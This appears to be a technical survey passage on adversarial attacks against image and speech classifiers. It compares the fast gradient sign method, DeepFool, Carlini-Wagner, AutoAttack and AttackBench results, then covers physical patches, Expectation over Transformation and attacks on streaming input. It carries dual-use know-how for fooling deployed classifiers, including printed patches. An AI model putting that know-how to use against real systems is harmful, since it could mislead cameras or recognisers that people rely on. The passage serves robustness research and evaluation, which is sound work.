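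| Norm | L∞, with an L2 version | L2, with versions for other Lp norms | L2, with separate attacks for L0 and L∞ |
| Target | Optional | None, unless the attacker fixes one rival class | One chosen class |
| Gradients per input | 1 | One per class at each step, usually for fewer than 3 steps | Up to 200,000 per target |
| Settings to choose | ε | Overshoot, maximum number of steps | κ, range of c, number and size of steps, starting points |
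| Exact solution if | the model is linear with two classes | the logits are linear | the logits are linear and c is large enough |

The 200,000 gradients come from trying 20 values of c with 10,000 optimiser steps each, as Carlini and Wagner did when they compared objectives. With 1,000 steps, which usually gave nearly the same result, the total is 20,000. DeepFool needs up to about 30 gradients on a ten-class dataset, but around 3,000 on ImageNet if the attacker considers every class.

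The last row leaves out the limits on pixel values, and none of its guarantees holds for a deep network, where the sign step can lower the loss, DeepFool can stop at a distant part of the boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner optimiser can settle in a local minimum.

### One input, three norms

On the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (0.6, 0.2), the attacks give these perturbations:

| Attack | Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
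|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, smallest budget that works | (−0.143, 0.143) | 2 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner L2 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 2 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | (0, 0.25) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each attack's perturbation is the smallest possible in the norm the attack was designed for, but larger than necessary in at least one other norm.

The sign step is only 1% too long in L2 here because the two weights are nearly equal in size. For a linear two-class model with n inputs and weights w, the sign step's L2 length is √n · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁ times the minimum. If a model has 100 inputs, one with a weight of 10 and the others with weights of 0.1, the sign step is about five times as long as DeepFool's in L2, while DeepFool's step is nearly twice as large in L∞. Measuring both attacks only in L2 would therefore make the sign method look much worse, even though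 its step is the smallest possible in L∞.

### The DeepFool comparison of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method on six networks. The table gives the average size of the perturbation divided by the size of the image, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool, L2 | Sign method, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | Sign method, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
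| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – | – |

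The DeepFool paper reports times from a graphics card for the ImageNet networks and from a laptop for the others, so the times are comparable only between attacks on the same network. On GoogLeNet, the sign method was ten times as fast as DeepFool, but its perturbations were 25 times as long. On LeNet with MNIST, the sign method's perturbations were as long as the images. The L-BFGS attack was much slower than DeepFool, and its perturbations were 4 to 30% longer on the four smaller networks.

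The choice of norm accounts for some of DeepFool's advantage over the sign method. On the four smaller networks, the sign method's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in L2, but only 2 to 3 times as large in L∞.

The choice of ε explains more of the difference in perturbation size between the two methods. DeepFool finds a separate distance for each image. For the sign method, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε per network, the smallest that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified. Suppose five images have smallest adversarial perturbations of sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Even a perfect attack that perturbs every image by the same amount needs 0.5 to fool the model on four of them. If it could choose the amount for each image, it would fool the model on all five with an average of 0.38.

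A better choice of ε would not have removed the whole difference, because one gradient gives only one direction. On some datasets, the sign method failed on some of the images even with a very large ε. The experiment shows that the sign method is a poor way to find the smallest perturbation, but Goodfellow and colleagues chose speed over that goal.

### The Carlini-Wagner comparison of 2016

Carlini and Wagner made a fairer test of the sign method by searching for the smallest working ε on each image. They also re-implemented DeepFool. These are their average L2 distances when any wrong label counts:

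| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both succeeded on every image, but the Carlini-Wagner attack had more attempts at each one. It needs a target class, so Carlini and Wagner ran it against all nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the result closest to the original image. On ImageNet they tried 100 randomly chosen classes instead of every wrong class, which could only have increased their distances. Having nine attempts may explain some of the attack's advantage, but probably not the fivefold difference in distance on CIFAR-10.

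The L∞ results cover the easiest target and a random one. Brackets show the success rate where it is below 100%, and the averages include only successful attacks.

| Data and target | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Fast gradient sign | Repeated sign steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 |
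| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 |
| ImageNet, easiest | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) |

The fast gradient sign method's single step works well when any wrong label will do, but poorly when the attacker wants a particular one. It moves the input in one fixed direction, which may never enter the target class's region. Carlini and Wagner tried many values of ε, so a failure means that none of them produced the target class. For the hardest target, the method's success rate was 0% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10.

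The three-way tie on ImageNet is weak evidence of the attacks' relative strength, because 0.004 is about 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Carlini and Wagner claim that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones, but repeated sign steps needed a smaller change on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target (0.0078 versus 0.0092). Some of that gap may come from the L∞ attack adjusting its threshold in 10% steps.

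Neither the sign method nor DeepFool has an L0 version, so Carlini and Wagner compared their L0 attack with JSMA. For random targets, their attack changed 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the better version of JSMA changed 45 and 58. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it examines every pair of pixel values, about 2³⁶ combinations at each step. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed 410 pixels on average on ImageNet, less than 0.5% of the image.

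Carlini and Wagner say their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and 10 times slower than repeated sign steps. They declined to publish exact times because they had optimised some of the programs much more than others. For example, they had made the L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster by running hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics card, but had not done the same for the L0 and L∞ attacks.

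Each attack took at most a few minutes per image. A few minutes is short enough for an attacker who needs one adversarial example, but far too long for adversarial training.

### An attack gives only an upper bound

An attack can show that a small perturbation fools a model, but its failure does not prove that none exists. On ImageNet, the sign method succeeded only 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the network resisted 98% of targeted attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image with much smaller changes.

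An attack that succeeds with a longer perturbation than necessary causes the same kind of error. On the curved boundary f(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂, DeepFool returned a perturbation of length 0.530, although the shortest possible was 0.442. A tester with a budget of 0.5 would have counted that input as robust. Both errors make a model look more robust than it is, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

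Only a proof gives a lower bound on robustness, and Carlini and Wagner note that proofs are much harder to obtain in practice. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a case with both bounds. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and the paper's attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. The network's developers had reported 96.38%, which is at least 2.4 points too high.

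Without a proof of robustness, a tester can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by combining attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first and second of four images, and another fools it on the second and third. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but together they fool the model on three of the four images, so its robust accuracy is at most 25%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

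Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

| Attack | Search per image | Connection to the earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | Repeated gradient steps, using signs under L∞ |
| APGD with the DLR loss | 100 steps for each of 9 targets | The same steps, with a rescaled logit gap |
| FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 targets | DeepFool's linear approximation of the boundary |
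| Square Attack | 5,000 model queries | None: random search without gradients |

An image that resists everything therefore takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries.

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, starting at twice the budget. In a 100-step run, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if progress has stalled at the current step size. It then continues from the best point found so far.

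The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss modifies the Carlini-Wagner logit gap. For a correctly classified image, it divides the gap between the highest and second-highest logits by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, whereas the plain logit gap grows from 2 to 200. The attacker tries to reduce the ratio to zero, where the top two classes tie. The targeted version also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

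Croce and Hein tested the losses on 43 networks. The average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner gap and 48.5% with DLR, so most of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from using a logit gap at all. DLR is more reliable than the Carlini-Wagner gap, which was up to 21 points worse on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

They then ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for every defence but one, and for that one it was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 defences and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

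The combination matters because each attack fails badly on some networks. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Across the 49 defences, the largest gap to the best attack was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD with DLR.

AutoAttack became the standard test in *RobustBench*. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to evaluate more than 120 models under L∞ and L2 budgets. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness, but points out that RobustBench includes no ordinary models for comparison, so it does not show how much accuracy robust models lose on clean images. That loss has shrunk but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

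AutoAttack's results are upper bounds too. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known robust accuracy, which may come from another attack. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test for new defences.

### AttackBench: the same budget for every attack

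AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, ranks attacks, whereas RobustBench ranks models. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. Computing the output and computing a gradient each count as one pass, so most attacks could take about 1,000 steps. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε, including the fast gradient sign method, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

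They score an attack by its optimality, which compares it with the best result that any tested attack found for each image:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks fool the model on every image. A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined attacks. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%.

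An attack can succeed on every image and still get a low score if its perturbations are longer than necessary. In the earlier example, the five images have minimum distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.9, A* is the average distance, 0.38. If an attack's perturbations are all twice the minimum length, A is 0.56 and the optimality is 0.34/0.52, or 65%.

These are L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks. DDN, the top-ranked L2 attack, is included for comparison. It controls the direction of each step separately from the size of the perturbation. The first column gives scores for the L2 version of the fast gradient step.

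| Network | Fast gradient | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.5% | 67.2% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Certified defence | 45.6% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 25.6% | 27.1% | 81.3% | 97.9% |
| Obfuscated gradients | 38.6% | 0.9% | 79.0% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 35.9% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| Average | 38.2% | 40.6% | 81.8% | 92.9% |
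| Average gradient passes | 20 | 255 | 912 | 998 |

This supports Carlini and Wagner's claim that their L2 attack finds much closer adversarial examples than DeepFool. On average, DeepFool is barely better than a single gradient step, mainly because it needed very large perturbations to change the label of every image on the network with obfuscated gradients. This is probably because DeepFool uses the gradient to decide how far to move as well as in which direction, so an unreliable gradient makes both wrong. For the fast gradient step, the search over ε sets the distance.

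The order is different under L∞. The sign method averaged 62.9% with 20 gradient passes, and two implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored about the same with more than 600 passes. DeepFool averaged 46.8%. All three were among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10. Two versions of APGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%, followed by the sign method repeated in many small steps, with 94.6%.

The limit of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage. Most implementations use 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the search. With its original settings, the attack might perform closer to DDN, but it would need far more computation.

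The choice of software also affects the results. On the undefended network, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack scored 96.0% in one library and 65.3% in another. Under L∞, one version scored 0.6% and another scored 61.7% on the same network. The loss function can matter as much. On ImageNet under L∞, APGD scored 97.0% in a library that uses DLR and 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that APGD, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero consistently do best on both datasets. They or their co-authors on AttackBench invented DDN and σ-zero, so the ranking is not fully independent. But the code is public, and the benchmark counts passes and measures perturbations the same way for every attack.

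### What each attack is used for now

None of the three attacks is now enough to test robustness by itself. Croce and Hein say that relying on PGD, or on weaker versions such as the fast gradient sign method, is one reason robustness gets overestimated. The sign method remains useful in single-step training, where speed matters more than finding the strongest perturbation.

DeepFool is still useful for a quick step to the boundary, but FAB and SuperDeepFool are better suited to robustness tests.

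Attacks that stop at the decision boundary are a poor choice against defences that add random noise, because a small change in the model can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein consider FAB unsuitable for testing randomised defences for this reason. DeepFool has the same weakness, and so does the Carlini-Wagner attack unless the attacker raises κ above zero.

The Carlini-Wagner objective has stayed in use more than the full attack has. The 2024 evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere and the 2025 study of ballot readers both used losses based on logit differences, without the original search for c. The full attack still makes sense when a tester wants a small L2 perturbation for one chosen target and can compute thousands of gradients per image.

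## What full access to the input means, and where each attack uses it

Carlini and Wagner's threat model gives the attacker complete access to the network and takes access to the image for granted. Other papers, such as *Gradient Similarity* (2018), describe the input in a little more detail. That paper, which proposes a way to detect attacks, rates attackers on their knowledge of the network and its defence and on their control over the input. It then assumes that they can always change any input feature. Neither factor covers whether the attacker has seen the input.

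"Full access" can therefore mean up to four things:

- White-box access to the model.
- Full observation: the attacker sees the complete input before choosing any part of the perturbation.
- Full modification: the attacker may change every component of the input, within the budget.
- Waiting: the input stays as it is, and the model does not process it, until the attacker has finished computing.

Full access to the input means that the attacker can see all of the input and change any part of it. An attacker can have this access without white-box access to the model, or white-box access without this. For example, someone who uploads a photograph to an online classifier sees and controls every pixel but may know nothing about the model. An attacker with a stolen copy of a face recognition model knows every weight but has not seen the picture that a door camera will take tomorrow.

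*Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020) treats access to the input separately from access to the model. It studies attacks on neural networks that analyse internet traffic, for example to identify the website someone is visiting. The attacker knows nothing about the upcoming packets and computes one perturbation for all of them in advance. The main attack uses the network's parameters, and an extension works without them.

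| | Sees all, may change all | Sees all, may change part | Doesn't see the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Fast gradient sign, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks on a stored image | A patch computed for one photograph | Traffic perturbations computed before the packets arrive |
| Black-box | Square Attack, a random search that queries the model | The one-pixel attack, which also searches without gradients | Traffic perturbations computed on one model and used against another |

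Some attackers do not fit exactly into any of these cells. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) considers an online service whose model keeps adjusting its parameters to the inputs it receives. The attacker has the model's original parameters but not the adjusted ones. They can choose their own inputs, but cannot see or change the inputs that other users submit to the same batch, including the victim's.

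### Where the assumptions enter

The fast gradient sign method uses the whole input once, to compute ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). In a deep network, each entry of this gradient can depend on every pixel, so an attacker without the lower half of an image cannot reliably compute the signs for the upper half either.

DeepFool also begins with a gradient at x, but if the first step doesn't change the label, the attacker adds that step to a copy of x and computes new gradients there. The attacker makes these copies, so they need to read the input only once. But each copy contains all of x plus the steps so far, so any part of x the attacker couldn't read would be missing from every copy.

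The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack has a free variable w for each pixel. At every optimiser step, the attacker runs the network on a new trial image and measures its distance from the input x. As with DeepFool, the attacker needs to read x only once for thousands of trials, but the trials take time.

| | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | One gradient at x | Scores and gradients at x and at moved copies of x | Logits and gradients at up to 200,000 trial images, and their distances from x |
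| Full modification | Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by ε | Pixels move in proportion to their gradients | One free variable per pixel |
| Waiting | 10 to 180 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds to 1.1 seconds | Up to a few minutes |

The times for the first two attacks come from the DeepFool experiments of 2015. The few minutes that Carlini and Wagner report are not a problem if the attacker can submit the image as a file whenever it is ready. But a camera that records 30 frames per second replaces each frame after 33 milliseconds. On 2015 hardware, only the sign method could have kept up, and only on the small networks for handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner's later attack on speech recognition takes much longer than their image attack, about an hour for one recording, according to *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019).

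Gong and colleagues claim that the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner speech attack all "require full observation and the freedom of changing any point" of the original sample. They conclude that the attacks don't work when the attacker can see only the past part of an input and change only the future part.

The claim is fair as a description of the published algorithms, and it applies equally to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on images. But it overstates what the methods need, because a small change to the formulas lets attackers modify only part of the input. They still need to observe the whole input, except on certain simple models.

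### Changing only part of the input

Let m be a mask, a list with a 1 for each component that the attacker may change and a 0 for every other component. The altered input is x + m ⊙ δ, where ⊙ multiplies the mask and the perturbation δ component by component. The attacker still computes the gradient from the complete input, but sets the gradient's entries to zero wherever the mask is zero.

For the fast gradient sign method, the step becomes ε · m ⊙ sign(g), which is still the best step for the linearised loss. DeepFool's two-class step becomes

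r = −f(x) · (m ⊙ w) / ‖m ⊙ w‖₂²

where w is the gradient of f. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker optimises only the variables of the permitted pixels. On the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (0.6, 0.2), the restriction has this effect:

| Attacker may change | Smallest ε for the sign method | DeepFool's step | Its L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 0.143 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 |
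| Only x₂ | 0.25 | (0, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| Only x₁ | 0.333 | (−0.333, 0) | 0.333 |

The attack still works in all three cases, but needs a larger perturbation when it can change only one input. On a linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude, an attacker who can change only a fraction p of the inputs needs 1/p times the L∞ budget and 1/√p times the L2 length. With 2% of the pixels, the L∞ budget must be 50 times as large. If 8/255 was just enough for the whole image, the attacker would now need 400/255, which is more than the difference between black and white.

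Real networks are less restrictive because some pixels matter far more than others. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack exploits this by running their L2 attack on a shrinking set of pixels. It therefore changes only part of the input, although the attacker chooses which part and may start with all of it.

An attacker who has to work within a fixed area usually gives up on small changes. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces the permitted pixels completely:

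x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The result is easy to see, so it only counts as a slight change in the L0 sense that most pixels stay the same.

### A patch covering 2% of the image

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested how small a visible patch could be. They attacked Inception v3 with a 42-by-42-pixel square in a 299-by-299 image, just under 2% of the area, and placed it near a corner so that it was unlikely to cover the main object.

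For each trial, they randomly chose an image, a target class and a location for the patch. They adjusted the patch by gradient steps that raised the target's logit and lowered the logit of the currently leading class, much as in the Carlini-Wagner objective. They stopped when the target's probability reached 90%, or after 10,000 steps. In these trials, the patch could contain values outside the valid range, brighter than white or darker than black. An attacker can use such values only with direct access to the numbers that enter the network.

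The patch reached 90% confidence in 79% of the trials and produced some wrong label in 98%. (The paper gives the number of trials as both 100 and 110, and elsewhere counts 75 successes in 100, so the 79% is approximate.)

Although the attacker changed only 2% of the image, they still needed to see all of it, because the patches depended heavily on the rest of the picture. When Karmon and colleagues moved a patch by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. Moving a patch to another image also failed unless they copied some of its surroundings with it.

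To make patches that worked elsewhere, they changed the training procedure. At each step they picked one of 100 training images and a location at random, inserted the same patch there, and took one gradient step. They made patches for 14 target classes this way and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

| Patch | Target with at least 90% confidence | Target is the top class | Any wrong label |
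|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one image and location, any values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Made for many images, any values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Made for many images, valid pixel values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The first two rows suggest that a patch can work without access to the particular image, and that the main loss is in confidence. The two experiments used different target classes and stopping rules, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Success also varied greatly between targets. On bananas, the patch for "baseball" succeeded 98% of the time and the one for "volcano" 6%. Karmon and colleagues suspect that classes recognisable from small details are easier targets than those recognisable from their overall shape.

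### The linear exception

A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the fast gradient sign step on the small classifier is (−ε, +ε) for every input with a positive label. An attacker can compute this step before seeing the input, but has to know the label, because an input with a negative label needs the opposite signs. An attacker who only wants inputs to be classified as negative can add (−ε, +ε) to all of them without knowing their labels.

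Goodfellow and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. Before clipping, the method adds the same pattern to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7. An attacker could therefore have prepared both patterns in advance and achieved the same result, knowing nothing about each image except whether it showed a 3 or a 7.

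On a linear model, DeepFool's step depends on the input only through the score f(x), which determines the step's length and which side of the boundary it starts from. The inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0.5) both have a score of 1 on the small classifier, so both get the step (−0.12, 0.16). The attacker therefore needs to know only the input's score. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack also needs only the score.

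An attacker who does not know the score can choose a budget large enough for the worst case. The highest possible score on the small classifier is 3, at the input (1, 0), and the sign step lowers the score by 7ε. A budget of 3/7, or about 0.43, therefore changes the label of every positive input, even after clipping. The input (0.6, 0.2) needed only 0.143, so an attacker who has not seen it uses three times the necessary budget.

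The exception is narrower with three or more classes. Even if the logits are linear, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss mixes the weights of all the classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, which depend on x. An attacker can get a fixed direction by choosing one rival class and using the gradient of the gap between its logit and the correct class's logit, but the nearest rival varies from input to input.

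### Why observation matters for other models

Computing a slope from only part of the input is difficult when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. Curvature alone does not cause this difficulty. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is −2x₁ whatever the value of x₂, so an attacker who sees only x₁ can still compute it.

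Take a model with the score

f(x) = 0.05 + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

and suppose that x₂ is 0.6 and that the attacker may change it by up to 0.3 but cannot change x₁. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁ − 0.5. Here are the scores for two possible values of x₁:

| x₁ | Original score | Score with x₂ lowered to 0.3 | Score with x₂ raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.11 |

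Both original inputs are positive. An attacker who sees x₁ can choose the right direction and change the label in both cases. If they don't see x₁, any change they make to x₂ within the budget fails on at least one of the two inputs. This difference comes only from what the attacker sees, since they know the full model and may change the same thing either way.

In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. A change in one part of an image can switch a ReLU unit on or off and alter the slopes for pixels elsewhere. The patches that stopped working after a shift of one pixel show how strong this dependence can be.

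An attacker who cannot see x₁ may still know how likely its values are. If x₁ is 0.9 in 80% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, the average slope with respect to x₂ is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. The attacker should therefore lower x₂, which succeeds 80% of the time. If the two values are equally likely, the average slope is zero and the attacker can do no better than 50%. The average is useful only to the extent that the likely inputs require similar perturbations.

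### Averaging over likely views

Attackers of physical objects have this problem even when the input doesn't arrive in sequence. They can paint an object or put a sticker on it, but the network receives a photograph whose angle, distance and lighting they don't know in advance. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack as made for a single viewpoint, where the attacker directly controls the network's input. Adversarial examples from such methods often stop working after a small rotation or change of scale.

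Their solution, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to optimise the average result over many possible views. Let t be a random transformation that turns the object's surface pattern x′ into the image that the network receives. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises the average over t of

log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

where P is the network's probability for the target class, d measures the visible difference from the original and λ sets the weight on that difference. As in the Carlini-Wagner attacks, the attacker combines success and distance in one objective, but measures both in the transformed image.

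At each step, the attacker picks random transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. For a three-dimensional object, a transformation includes rendering the object from a particular angle. Once the angle and lighting are fixed, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at a time and reused up to 32 of them in the next step, because preparing new views took a lot of computation.

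They attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes:

| Attacked item | Views tested | Classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, in simulation | 1,000 per image | 96.4% |
| 10 three-dimensional models with 20 targets each, in simulation | 100 per model and target | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% |

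The network still recognised the turtle in 2% of its photographs and the baseball in 10%. Without the perturbation, it had recognised both printed objects every time. The physical test covered only two objects, and the photographers chose viewpoints as they walked around them, so the percentages are only rough estimates for a random view. They still show that adversarial examples can survive a change of angle.

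A perturbation that has to work across many views must be larger. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern has to change the image more to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling than to survive only rotations of up to 30 degrees. If the possible views are too varied, no pattern works. Their extreme example is a transformation that replaces each pixel with a random value.

Averaging also lets the attacker finish before anyone takes the photograph, so the input doesn't have to be held back while the attack runs. But the attacker still needs a lot of information in advance. For the turtle, this was its exact shape and original surface, a realistic range of views and white-box access to the network.

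Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used the same approach with less information about the scene. They averaged over training images as well as over the patch's position, size and rotation:

maximise over p the average of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

A applies transformation t to patch p and inserts the result into image x at location l. The objective has no term for distance from the original image, so the patch can look like anything. "Adversarial Patch" describes a printed patch for the class "toaster", placed on a table next to a banana. The patch changed the network's prediction from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99% confidence. The paper also reports training patches on four networks and testing them on a fifth, which requires no white-box access to the target.

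These patches have to be larger. Karmon and colleagues report that Brown's white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, and that a disguised version had to cover about 35%. Their own patches, which covered 2% of the image, also worked on new images but were not designed for printing.

More recent measurements show that the effectiveness of printed patches depends strongly on the view. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached a printed patch to each of seven ordinary items, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs per scene. The patches produced the target class in 45% of the photographs overall, but the rate varied widely. The last column below shows what Yuan and Zhang would have predicted by warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into an image of the scene, a common shortcut in such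 tests.

| Distance | Angle from the front | Success in photographs | Predicted from a flat picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |

The clearest failures are the close views from steep angles. From there, a real patch looks narrow and is partly hidden, while the flat picture still shows too much of its front. Angle alone does not explain the failures, because the success rate from the same angles is high at 1 to 3 metres. Differences between the seven scenes may account for some of the pattern.

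Averaging works only as well as the attacker's chosen views match the real ones. An attacker who averages over warped flat pictures may optimise for views that no camera will record. In Yuan and Zhang's simulated tests, transformations that accounted for the scene's geometry made the patches work from a wider range of positions.

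## Why the attacks fail when the input arrives over time

Speech, video and sensor readings reach the model piece by piece. An attacker altering them live cannot change the pieces the model has already received and does not yet know the ones to come. By contrast, an attacker can finish a printed patch in advance, because its pattern stays the same whatever the camera does next.

### The causal constraint and its two versions

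An input that arrives over time is a sequence x₁, …, xₙ, where xₜ is the part that arrives at time t, such as a sound sample or a video frame, and δₜ is the perturbation added to xₜ. If the input is stored, the attacker can use the whole sequence to choose each δₜ. Under the causal constraint, which applies while the input is still arriving, each δₜ can depend only on data the attacker has already seen, and the attacker cannot change data the model has already processed.

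Gong and colleagues write the constraint with a delay d, the time the attacker needs to process the data and emit a response:

δₜ = g(x₁, …, x_{t−d−1}) for t > d + 1, and δₜ = 0 otherwise

Here g is the attacker's rule for choosing perturbations. Even with no delay, the attacker must choose δₜ before xₜ arrives. This is true of sound in a room, where the microphone has already recorded a sample by the time the attacker hears it.

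Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, let the attacker see and change the current input too:

δₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ)

This version fits an attacker who intercepts each camera frame on its way to the model. It gives the attacker more freedom than Gong's version does, because they can hold an item for as long as it takes to alter it.

Gong's target is a voice-command recogniser that gives one answer for a one-second recording, while Joe and colleagues attack models that give an answer at every step, such as a steering angle for each frame. They add up the losses over all the steps and limit the size of each perturbation δₜ separately. To reproduce Gong's goal, they set the weight on every step's loss except the last to zero, but their attacker still sees the current input.

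One formula covers both versions and the offline attacks as well:

δₜ = g(x₁, …, x_{t+k})

In Gong's version k is −(d + 1), and in Joe's it is 0. If k is positive, the attacker delays the stream by k items. With a large enough k, they see the whole input, which the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks require.

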